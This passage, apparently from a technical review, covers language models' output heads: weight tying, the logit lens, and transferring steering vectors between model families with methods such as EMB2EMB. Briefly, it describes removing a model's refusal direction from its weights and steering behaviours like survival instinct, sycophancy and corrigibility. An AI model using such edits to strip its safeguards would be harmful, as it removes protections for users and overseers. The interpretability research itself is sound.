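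They then multiplied the gradient from the tied matrix's input role by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from single training runs.

Lopardo and colleagues interpret the higher lens divergence as a penalty in tied models' early layers, though they caution that later layers may make up for it. In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 comparisons, however, training of the tied models' lenses probably hadn't converged. These lenses did worse than one that gave every token the same probability, which would diverge from the output by at most 15.6 bits in GPT-Neo and 17.2 bits in Qwen3, assuming Lopardo and colleagues measured the divergence in the usual direction. A tuned lens starts out as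 a logit lens, which in a tied model tends to predict the input token, so part of the gap may be left over from that starting point. The OLMo result is more credible, but its two models had different training data.

A tied embedding matrix resembles an ordinary output matrix, and the output head functions in much the same way in tied and untied models, which suggests that interventions there can carry over between them. Any drawback of tying probably affects the early layers.

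### Separating tying from size

Only the small Llama and Qwen models have tied embeddings, so a difference between a small and a large model could come from either tying or size. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment on Qwen3, pushing the state towards the correct token worked more often at 14 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, but only the smaller model has tied embeddings.

A few studies have trained tied and untied versions of the same network. Batley and Saha (*Leviathan*, 2026) used a model of about 400 million parameters, and Luo, Cai and colleagues (*Onóna*, 2026) used two smaller sizes. The table shows prediction error in nats, where lower is better.

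| Study | Size when tied | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 142 million | 2.874 | 2.882 |
| Luo and colleagues | 330 million | 2.643 | 2.646 |
| Batley and Saha | 407 million | 2.784 | 2.801 |

The untied models did slightly worse despite having more parameters. Luo and colleagues trained the 142-million-parameter tied model twice with different random seeds, and the two runs differed by 0.008, about the same as the difference between the tied and untied models. In Batley and Saha's experiment, the gap shrank from 0.178 to 0.017 during training, so a longer run might have closed it. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also reports broadly similar errors for tied and untied models.

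These experiments separate the effect of tying from that of block size, but not from that of total parameter count, because untying adds a second matrix (about 205 million parameters in Batley and Saha's model). They also measure prediction rather than steering or lens readings, so nobody seems to have isolated the effect of tying on either. Running the logit lens on one of these matched pairs would be an easy way to start.

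Model size doesn't determine tying in every family. Gemma ties its embeddings at every size, according to *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), and Land and Bartolo list Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+ as tied. OLMo 2 and 3 are untied at every size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that token vectors cluster by typographic similarity in both tied and untied models, so at least some of the geometry doesn't depend on tying.

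Billa's steering results do not suggest a large effect from tying either. Across the controlled concepts, lens accuracy predicted steering equally well in Gemma 2 2B, which has tied embeddings, and Pythia 2.8B, which does not. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that tying makes no difference.

### Editing the state and editing the matrix

A vector added after the final normalisation adds the same bias to the logits whether or not the model ties its embeddings. Tying matters much more when a researcher edits the unembedding matrix *W*, because in a tied model the edit also changes the input embeddings.

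Suppose we double A's row in the two-token model, from (1, 0) to (2, 0), to make A more likely. For the final state (3, 4), A's probability rises from 0.43 to 0.64. In an untied model, the edit has no other effect on this prediction. In a tied model, it also doubles A's input vector. If the current token is A and the blocks add (2, 4), the final state changes from (1, 0) + (2, 4) = (3, 4) to (2, 0) + (2, 4) = (4, 4), provided the blocks add the same as before. A's probability then rises to 0.73. The edit therefore raises A's probability more right after another A, which could encourage repetition.

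Edits that block a direction have a similar side effect. To stop a model from representing refusal, a researcher might remove the refusal direction from the embedding matrix as well as from the sublayers' output matrices. In a tied model, this also makes the output head ignore that direction. The simplest remedy is to give the output head its own copy of the matrix before editing either one, which uses some extra memory. LM-Steer transforms every row of the unembedding matrix, but a researcher can avoid the problem by applying an equivalent change to the normalised state instead.

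Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Weight Tying* that sharing a matrix also doesn't make reading out a token the inverse of embedding it. Suppose token A's row is (1, 0) and token B's is (0.8, 0.6). Adding A's vector to the normalised state raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 0.8. To raise A's logit by 1 without changing B's, we have to add (1, −1.33), which is 53 degrees from A's vector. So even in a tied model, the vector that represents a token differs from the one that raises only that token's logit.

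Gu and colleagues propose *pseudo-inverse tying*, which constructs the embedding and unembedding matrices so that unembedding reverses embedding. It lowered training perplexity from 34.0 to 28.1 when they continued training Qwen3-0.6B-Base. But when they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch, perplexity was 65.0 with this method and 18.3 with ordinary tying. They argue that the method would make the logit lens more reliable, but they tested training and fine-tuning, not lens readings.

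### GPT-Neo's constant offset

GPT-Neo, one of the models on which the logit lens fails, has an unusual embedding matrix. In informal measurements of its 125-million-parameter version, the rows had an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector had a length of about 11. Nearly all of each row is therefore an offset shared by every token. The average cosine similarity between rows was above 0.9, compared with about 0.2 in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the mean reduced GPT-Neo's average similarity almost to zero.

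The offset has no effect when the matrix scores tokens. If each row is $w_t = m + u_t$, where *m* is the offset and $u_t$ is the part specific to the token, then

$$n\cdot w_t = n\cdot m + n\cdot u_t$$

for a normalised state *n*. The first term is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. Training on the output therefore does nothing to remove the offset.

But GPT-Neo ties its embeddings, so *m* also enters the residual stream with every input token. It dominates the state there because the token-specific part has a length of only about 3. It also distorts the lens's output before the first block. The input token's match with its own row adds about 3 × 3 = 9 to its score, but any row that extends one unit further along *m* than the input token's row gains 11. This agrees with the informal finding that scoring any GPT-Neo embedding against the same matrix returns the token with the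 longest row.

The offset might also explain some of the lens's failure in later layers. Until some block cancels it, it stays in the residual stream and favours the same tokens in every context. Belrose and colleagues found a persistent skew of this kind in GPT-Neo-2.7B. However, the measurements of the offset come from a much smaller model, and nobody seems to have tested whether subtracting it from the states repairs the lens.

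Models can be trained without such an offset. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the mean from the output matrix during training. In tied models, this also subtracts the same vector from every input embedding, and the method worked about as well as in untied models.

### Word frequency in GPT-2's final bias

The bias *b* in GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a fixed term, *Wb*, to the logits. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) found that this term mainly favours common words. In GPT-2 Small, the term's value for each token had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training text.

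They then removed the bias and compared the model's average prediction with word frequencies in the training text. The divergence between the two rose in every size of GPT-2, but much more in the small ones.

| GPT-2 size | Divergence from word frequencies | Without the bias | Perplexity | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
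| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Weakening the bias instead of removing it can be useful. With half the bias, GPT-2 Large generated slightly more varied text, and its perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9.

The bias also affects the logit lens. Applying the whole output head to an early layer of GPT-2 Small adds *Wb* to the reading, so common words may rank highly even if the state contains nothing about them. The plots in *interpreting GPT* omit the bias and so avoid this problem. Omitting it is probably better for finding out what the state contains, although the readings will then not match the model's output at the last layer.

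Llama and Qwen have no such bias, so they must encode word frequency elsewhere, perhaps in a component that most of their final states share. This could make them respond differently to very strong steering before the final normalisation. GPT-2 adds its bias after the normalisation rescales the state, so common words keep their advantage however strong the steering is. In Llama or Qwen, strong enough steering would make the frequency information negligible, along with the rest of the original state. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tested it.

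### Output biases, multipliers and soft-capping

Some models modify the logits after the unembedding. The simplest change is an output bias *c*, which gives

$$y = Wn + c$$

Of the 24 models that Land and Bartolo list, only two older ones, GPT-J and Phi-2, have an unembedding bias. Like the *Wb* term in GPT-2, this bias adds a fixed offset to each token's logit, but it can set each token's offset independently. It doesn't interfere with steering.

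A *logit multiplier* replaces *y* with *sy* for some constant *s*. Cohere's Command R and IBM's Granite models use one. It changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. In the two-token model, a multiplier of 0.5 halves the gap between the logits for (3, 4), and B's probability falls from 0.57 to 0.54. Code that leaves out the multiplier will find the right top token but compute the wrong probabilities. In an untied model, a researcher can fold the multiplier into *W*. In a tied model, this would also rescale the input embeddings, so the multiplier has to stay separate.

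*Soft-capping* keeps every logit between −*k* and *k*:

$$y' = k\tanh(y/k)$$

Google's Gemma 2 soft-caps its final logits at 30, which turns logits of 40 and 20 into about 26.1 and 17.5. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 to 8.6, and the odds between the two tokens fall from about 485 million to one to about 5,500 to one. The cap therefore changes probabilities and divergences in Gemma 2 but not lens accuracy, which depends only on the top token.

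In a capped model, a fixed vector added after the normalisation no longer acts as a fixed logit bias. Raising a logit by 1 before the cap raises it by nearly 1 afterwards if it started near 0, but by only about 0.24 if it started at 40. Adding the same amount to every logit before the cap also changes the gaps between them afterwards. In the example, adding 5 to both logits reduces the gap after the cap from 8.6 to 6.7. An offset like GPT-Neo's, which softmax would otherwise cancel, could therefore change a capped model's predictions.

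These settings can change between releases, so a tool that supports several families should read them from each model's configuration file. All three leave the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix in place, and a tool can account for them with one extra line of code.

Luo and colleagues' own design, onóna, changes the output head more deeply. It has two unembedding matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and mixes the probabilities they produce:

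$$p = g\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_1 n) + (1-g)\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_2 n)$$

The weight *g* depends only on the current input token, and the input embedding is the average of the two matrices. This design lowered prediction error in 11 of 12 comparisons, at sizes up to a billion parameters. With it, a steering vector produces two different logit biases, $W_1v$ and $W_2v$, whose balance changes with each input token. A vector that promotes a word through one matrix could suppress it through the other. Reading a vector's effect from only one matrix would be unreliable, because using either matrix alone raised the error in all 16 tests at the two smaller sizes, by 0.19 to 0.86 nats.

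## Can the unembedding carry a steering direction between families?

Many words are tokens in several model families, and each family's unembedding matrix has a row for each of them. A map that turns Llama's rows for "dog", "river" and thousands of other shared words into Qwen's rows might also turn a Llama steering vector into one that works in Qwen. This approach works fairly well between models in the same family. It works moderately well across families for single words, but the cross-family evidence on broader behaviours comes from maps fitted to hidden states.

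### Why copying a vector fails

Copying a vector fails when two models differ in width or, like the two-token model and its rotated twin, in coordinates. The final normalisation limits which changes of coordinates leave a model's outputs the same. Suppose another twin stores the second coordinate at double size and halves B's unembedding row to compensate. Without normalisation, it behaves like the original, since the state (3, 4) becomes (3, 8) and the logits are still 3 and 4. With RMSNorm, the doubling also raises the root mean square from 3.54 to 6.04, so the logits change. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that RMSNorm allows only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, once the gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices. The proof covers rewriting one model in new coordinates, so it doesn't show that two separately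 trained models are rotations of each other.

### How EMB2EMB works

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, proposed a method called EMB2EMB for carrying a steering vector *v* from a source model to a target model. It has four steps:

1. Sample 100,000 tokens that both models have, and take each token's unembedding row from the source ($w_t$) and the target ($w'_t$).
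2. Fit a matrix *A* that brings the source rows as close as possible to the target rows, by least squares:

$$A = \arg\min_A \sum_t \|A w_t - w'_t\|^2$$

3. Multiply the source's steering vector by *A*.
4. Add the result to the target's residual stream at a chosen layer, with strength α:

$$h' \leftarrow h' + \alpha A v$$

The matrix doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths. In the rotated twin, A's row changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and B's from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Fitting the matrix to these two pairs recovers the quarter turn. The fitted matrix then maps the steering vector (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which works in the twin.

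Lee and colleagues justify the method with the reasoning behind the logit lens. That reasoning explains why the direct effect should transfer, but not why the target's later blocks should respond to the vector as the source's did.

EMB2EMB also treats a steering vector as if it were a row, although a row is multiplied with the hidden state to give a logit, while a steering vector is added to the state. In the stretched twin, the row for B is half as long as in the original, but a steering vector towards B has to be twice as long to have the same effect. EMB2EMB would learn to halve the vector, so without normalisation a vector that should raise B's logit by 1 would raise it by only 0.25. Rows and steering vectors change in the same way under a rotation, so the method works best if the two models differ by something close to a rotation.

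### The original tests stayed within families

Lee and colleagues defined a family as a set of models with the same tokeniser, and studied GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the similarity between each pair in each model, and correlated the results across models. The results agreed closely for most models of the same family, but not for the Gemma 2 models. For the larger Llama models, which have untied embeddings, the results agreed with those of the others when computed from the unembedding rows, but not from the input vectors.

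They then tested steering on Llama 3 and GPT-2. The Llama vectors covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each test question had two answers, such as taking a million dollars today or a billion in a year, and the score was the model's probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B models changed the 8B model's choices much as its own vectors did, over a range of steering strengths. Lee and colleagues judged this from the shapes of the curves and gave no overall percentage.

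For GPT-2, researchers subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. Vectors from other GPT-2 sizes usually reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. These vectors were compared only with the model's own vector and with no steering, so the results don't show how much a random direction would have reduced toxicity.

The transferred vectors' closest tokens were also similar to those of the original vectors, though not identical. When Lee and colleagues reversed the 8B model's vector for immediate reward, its closest tokens were forms of "wait". After transfer to the 3B model, the closest tokens still included "Wait" and "waiting", but also "two" and "three".

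None of these tests transferred a steering direction between families. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Han and colleagues used a linear map between word embeddings to move LM-Steer from GPT-2 Large to other models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-J comes from a different developer, EleutherAI, but uses GPT-2's tokeniser, so matching the tokens was easy.

EMB2EMB has also been useful for studying reasoning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles that ask for an equation with a given result. They trained a probe to detect when the model had found a correct solution, then used EMB2EMB to transfer the probe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The transferred probe helped them find feed-forward vectors for words about success and failure, which they used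 to identify 351 attention heads (of 1,920) involved in checking answers. Disabling these heads nearly always made the model reject a correct solution, though it usually corrected itself afterwards.

A probe, like an unembedding row, turns a state into a score, so EMB2EMB may suit probes better than steering vectors. But the 14B model is derived from Qwen2.5, so this transfer did not cross families either.

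### What different tokenisers leave in common

A researcher can match tokens between families only when the same string is a token in both vocabularies. Among the 40,000 most frequent English words, Murphy and Brostow counted 13,369 that are single tokens in all five of Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They left out capitalised words, words of three letters or fewer and function words, so the full overlap is larger.

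Fitting a map from Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 4,096 independent rows, one for each coordinate of its states. These words provide enough rows, but 100,000 tokens would average out noise much better. Because the words are all ordinary English, the map may also work poorly for directions that act mainly through punctuation, code, word fragments or other languages.

Different families arrange these words in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow compared the pattern of similarities among 1,456 of them in 207 pairs of models from different families. They used centred kernel alignment, which is about 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.64 for the unembedding rows and 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

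They also used the Jacobian lens to trace each row back to earlier layers:

$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the row with the gain folded in and $v_t$ is the direction at layer ℓ that most raises token *t*'s score. For these vectors, the agreement between families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 near the end. The later blocks therefore add to the agreement already present in the unembedding matrices.

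Murphy and Brostow's steering test comes closest to a cross-family trial of EMB2EMB. They fitted maps on 6,000 words for 56 combinations of source and target model, then transferred vectors for 300 other words. They compared how the transferred vector and the target's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, because pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of changes.

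| Map | Middle of the network | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map between unembedding rows | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation between Jacobian-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Linear map between Jacobian-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A rotation fitted on shuffled words scored zero or below. The unembedding rows therefore carry much information between families, but their score fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 a fifth to a third of the way through the network. At those depths, a map must account for what the later blocks do. The correlation also measures only the pattern of side effects, so a transferred vector could score well even if its effect was much weaker than the target's own.

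In another test, they transferred word vectors from Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Gemma to Qwen3-VL 2B and added them to its image-processing part. Maps between unembedding rows made the model name the new object, such as an elephant instead of a dog, in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for rotations between Jacobian-lens vectors. This is strong evidence that directions for object names can transfer between families, but refusal and sycophancy have no unembedding row to transfer.

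### Maps between hidden states

Fitting the map to hidden states avoids the tokeniser problem, because a researcher can run both models on the same texts and match their states at the end of each text, however the tokenisers divide it. Murphy and Brostow found that such maps did slightly better than Jacobian-lens maps in language models, with correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map.

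Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested maps of this kind on broader concepts. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and fitted each map on 12,800 ordinary texts without concept labels. To carry a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they multiplied it by the map between them. To use a Llama probe on Qwen, they mapped Qwen's states back to Llama and applied the probe there.

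The steering strengths were set so that every vector changed predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Probes transferred more reliably, keeping 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and did better than steering in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some of the loss may be due to the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than ordinary text.

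They also tested factual recall with 4,000 questions from PopQA, using a direction that separated questions a model could answer from those it couldn't. In cases where a model's wrong answer had varied between attempts, its own vector raised the rate at which it said it didn't know by 18 to 44 percentage points. Transferred vectors achieved 30 to 79 per cent of this gain. The low end is unimpressive, because in Qwen even a random direction achieved 9 of the 30 points. The three models also agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so a vector for "unknown" may partly represent gaps in the source model's knowledge.

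Other cross-family results are encouraging but harder to compare:

- *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated concept directions from Gemma into Llama with a rotation. Averaged across layers, they scored 5.6 points lower than Llama's own vectors on its measure of steering faithfulness.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) moved a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen through a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features for both models. The behaviour looked very similar in the two models, but this was a demonstration of a single transfer.
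- Agarwal (2026) tried all 20 combinations of source and target among five models. As *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) recounts, transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0 per cent and the models' own vectors 68.0, a difference that was not significant. The baseline was already 65.7 per cent, so the models' own vectors had little effect for a transfer to match.

Results can be uneven even within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred steering vectors for the language of a response from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but hardly at all for others, so an average success rate can hide failures on individual languages.

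*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps steering vectors from small models to large ones and adds the map's constant term to the result. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this constant should cancel, because a steering vector is a difference between two states. Including it adds the same offset to every transferred vector.

### Giving the same answer for different reasons

Two models can give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, to find out when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

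They measure a model's answer by the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no", written ℓ. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation of ℓ between two models across questions. For *attribution fidelity*, they delete one sentence at a time, record the change in ℓ, and compute the squared correlation of those changes between the models. If deleting a sentence lowers ℓ from 2 to 0.5 in one model but only from 2 to 1.9 in another, the models give the same original answer but depend on that sentence to different degrees.

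Over all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Much of the gap arises because most models can distinguish questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the others. The gap shrinks or reverses when the correct answer is held constant, as shown in the table.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
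| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two models may agree on most answers in a mixed set of questions only because both are usually right. High agreement on answers therefore doesn't show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

These measures also bear on whether a single linear map could connect two models. Suppose a matrix *A* turns one model's normalised state *n* into the other's, and also matches their directions for "yes" minus "no", *q* and *q*′, up to a factor *c*:

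$$n' \approx An, \quad A^{\top}q' \approx c\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad n'\cdot q' \approx c\,(n\cdot q)$$

Both fidelities would then be close to 1. The measured values are lower, so any such map is probably rough, at least for this task. Random noise can't explain the shortfall, because repeated measurements of attribution agreed at 0.913 or better.

Chlenski and colleagues examined the internals of the open models to find where they differed. Deleting a sentence changed the final state by similar amounts across models (median squared correlation 0.843), but how far that change pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent (0.201). The final normalisation contributed little, since its rescaling was 6 to 16 per cent as large as the direct change. Attention patterns were very similar across models (0.904) but barely predicted which deletions mattered.

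Agreement also depended on depth. In a logit lens analysis of ten pairs of open models, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity both began low and rose from about halfway through the network. Prediction fidelity was the higher of the two in the late layers. For unrelated word pairs, such as "fun" and "new", agreement fell with depth, so the rise seems specific to answering the question.

Even attribution fidelity is only indirect evidence about internal causes. It shows which sentences affect the answer, but two models could respond identically to every deletion and still compute their answers differently. Chlenski and colleagues did not test steering vectors, which they list as future work.

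An open model can still sometimes be a useful guide to a closed one. When a single sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5 14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82 per cent of the time. The rate was 29 per cent by chance and 63 per cent for a simple word-overlap method. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve its success rate.

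## What evidence would establish a universal intervention point?

No experiment so far has tested the output head in many model families at comparable intervention strengths. The experiments used different behaviours, layers and ways of setting the strength, so a difference between two results could come from the models or from the methods. A better test would start by defining "universal".

### Universality by design and by learning

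Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually use "universality" for a claim about what networks learn. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They define a *feature* as a direction in a layer's activations that stands for something, such as a curve in an image, and a *circuit* as a set of features and the weights connecting them. They found curve detectors in four image-recognition networks with different designs.

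"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its own evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. A fur detector and a dog detector respond to many of the same images, so a correlation between two networks' neurons doesn't show that both have the same feature. According to the paper, researchers would have to characterise several features in detail, find those same features in many models, and then show that similar weights connect them.

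Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, came closer to this standard by using networks small enough to understand almost completely. One of their tasks amounts to finding the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. They analysed networks with two architectures, trained on seven tasks of this type. All the networks represented each of the two inputs as a matrix, multiplied the matrices, and used the unembedding to find the answer that matched the product.

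However, there are several ways to represent shuffles as matrices, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different ones. In 50 runs on the card task, most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for *weak universality*, in which models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The result counts against *strong universality*, in which all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

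The card task also shows how directional transfer could fail while functional sharing holds. Different representations are perpendicular when compared across all 120 shuffles, so if two networks had no representation in common, the best linear map between their embeddings would be zero. Both networks would give correct answers by the same method, but the map would carry no steering direction from one to the other. Real language models are not this extreme, since word directions do transfer between them.

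GPT-2 and Qwen3 both have an output head by design, and even in an untrained network with random weights, the head responds to a token's unembedding row in the same way. Repeating each intervention on an untrained copy of the model would therefore be a simple control. Any effect that also appears there comes from the design, and only effects that need the trained weights are evidence that the families learned something in common.

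### A claim and a refutation for each sense of sharing

The table states each sense of sharing as a claim that an experiment could refute. The thresholds of 90 per cent and one half are arbitrary, but researchers should set their own before seeing any results.

| Sense | Testable claim | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Structural sharing | In every model, one normalisation and one matrix with a row per token turn a single final state into the logits | One model whose logits this calculation cannot reproduce |
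| Functional sharing | In at least 90 per cent of families, a vector made by the same recipe and added at the output head changes a behaviour more than the controls do | Enough failures to show that the true share is below 90 per cent |
| Directional transfer | A vector carried from one family to another has at least half the effect of the target model's own vector | An effect that is reliably below half |

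The structural claim is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. The functional claim needs a success rate, because a single failure could just mean that someone computed a poor vector. For directional transfer, the target model's own vector must first be shown to work, because matching a vector that doesn't work is not evidence of transfer.

The claims must also specify which models they cover. "All decoder-only transformers" includes designs that nobody has invented yet, so a sample can refute a claim about them but never confirm it. Researchers are most likely to find a shared point among pre-norm models, but that group leaves out Gemma and OLMo, and a point shared only by pre-norm models is hardly universal. Current open models are a better choice because researchers can list them and inspect their weights. Most files in public repositories are copies or fine-tuned versions of a few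 base models, though, so the list should contain base models grouped by developer and design. The results would not be direct evidence about closed models.

### Does the captured state reproduce the logits?

Before comparing families, researchers should check that they have captured the right state by passing it through the output head and comparing the result with the model's own logits. This check is the only test needed for structural sharing. It also supports tests of the other two claims by catching coding errors that could otherwise look like differences between models.

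Ruscio and Thompson found such an error in an earlier version of their own study. Their code, perhaps like Billa's, normalised a final state that the software had already normalised. On 50 questions per model, the top token from the doubly normalised state matched the model's own top token in 16 to 88 per cent of cases. After the correction, the match was 96 to 100 per cent. The error had a larger effect on the Qwen3 models, where agreement was 0 to 34 per cent before the correction and 98 to 100 per cent after it. The remaining mismatches in those models were exact ties between tokens.

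In the two-token model, normalising twice can change which token ranks first. Suppose the gains are 1.2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. Normalising the state (3, 4) once gives (1.02, 1.13), so B ranks first. Normalising it again gives (1.14, 1.05), so A ranks first. If both gains were 1, the second pass would change nothing. The damage therefore depends on how unequal a model's gains are, which may explain why it varied so much between models.

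A check based only on correlation could have missed the problem. In Qwen2.5 3B, the wrong logits had a correlation of 0.956 with the right ones, but the top token matched only 16 per cent of the time. The check should therefore compare the top tokens and measure the largest difference in any logit.

The error affected a conclusion about model families. The earlier version reported that raising the correct token's score to a typical level almost never changed the top token in Qwen2.5 3B, and it divided the models into two groups by what limited them. In the corrected study, the same kind of edit works in 90.7 per cent of that model's failures, much as it does in the other models. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the division. They also changed their prompts and selection of questions, so the correction may not account for the whole difference between the two results.

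The choice of capture point can also change a direction's effect on the model, even without any error. Kazei computed his refusal direction from normalised states but added it before the normalisation. When he recomputed the direction from unnormalised states, it distinguished refusals from wrong answers equally well but had only half the effect. Researchers should therefore use the same capture point in every family and report it.

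Researchers can capture the right state and still apply an edit in the wrong place. To check the edit's location, they can add a known vector *v* after the final normalisation and confirm that the logits change by *Wv*, where *W* is the unembedding matrix, allowing for any multiplier or cap the model applies.

### Tools for working across families

Testing the same intervention across families is difficult partly because each family's code uses different names and formats. For example, the list of blocks is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that gives the parts of each model standard names, such as `ln_final` for the final normalisation and `lm_head` for the unembedding. With these names, the same few lines of code can apply the logit lens or a steering vector to GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. The library runs the original Hugging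 Face model code, so it doesn't change the model's calculations.

When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, attention weights add up to 1, interventions change the output, and skipping layers works. These checks caught a change in the Hugging Face software on the day it came out. Llama and Qwen blocks had started to return their states in a different format, which caused unnoticed errors in many experiments. A change like this that affects only some families can easily be mistaken for a real difference between them.

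Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks, not guarantees. They don't include reconstructing the logits from the final state, so they could miss a state that has been normalised twice, which still has the right shape. Taking the state from the last block, as nnterp allows, should avoid this error, but researchers still need to run the reconstruction check themselves.

TransformerLens originally rebuilt every model inside one common implementation, so the same code worked on every supported model, but adding new models took a lot of work. Version 3.0 instead connects to the Hugging Face model through an adapter for each architecture. According to its documentation, TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families, and by default its logits and activations match those of the original Hugging Face model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*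 describes a test of the shapes of internal states across several models.

TransformerLens has an optional compatibility mode that processes the weights as older versions did. This can change internal states without changing the predictions, so a study should use the same setting for every model. Even when the logits match, a researcher's own code may still apply the output head incorrectly to a captured state.

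### A fair comparison of families

The test should vary the placement of normalisation and the tying of embeddings separately. Existing models cover all four combinations.

| | Tied embeddings | Untied embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Sublayer outputs normalised | Gemma 3 | OLMo 3 |

The bottom row has only one family in each cell, so a difference between Gemma and OLMo could also come from their training data or other parts of their designs. In the top row, the tied models are smaller, so size could also explain a difference. Researchers could address both problems by also steering the matched small models from the studies of tying and normalisation placement, because those models differ in only one setting.

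Intervention strengths also need to be comparable across models. In Kazei's experiments, a strength of 500 was about a third of the average state's length in Qwen3-1.7B, while a strength of 300 in either direction disrupted Llama 3.2 3B. His first tests on Gemma 2 2B used interventions 6 to 25 times as long as the model's states, so he added tests with much smaller ones.

Setting the dose as a fraction of the state's length would help, but it ignores gains, multipliers and caps. It is better to match the effect on the output, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Researchers could run each model on *N* texts unrelated to the behaviour and choose the strength α at which the predictions change by a fixed average amount κ:

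$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i\,\|\,p_i^{(\alpha)}\big) = \kappa$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's normal prediction for text *i* and $p_i^{(\alpha)}$ is its prediction with steering. A model that halves its logits, for instance, would get roughly twice the dose. Testing several values of κ would show whether one method is better only at low or high doses. If a vector's effect saturates before reaching κ, the study should report that instead of leaving the model out.

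Each family would then need several comparisons:

- **Random directions of the same length.** With three random directions, a steering vector that is no better than random will still come out on top one time in four. With 19, this falls to one time in 20.
- **A plain logit bias.** This raises the scores of a few words that typically open the desired response. The comparison shows whether a steering vector does anything more than promote those words.
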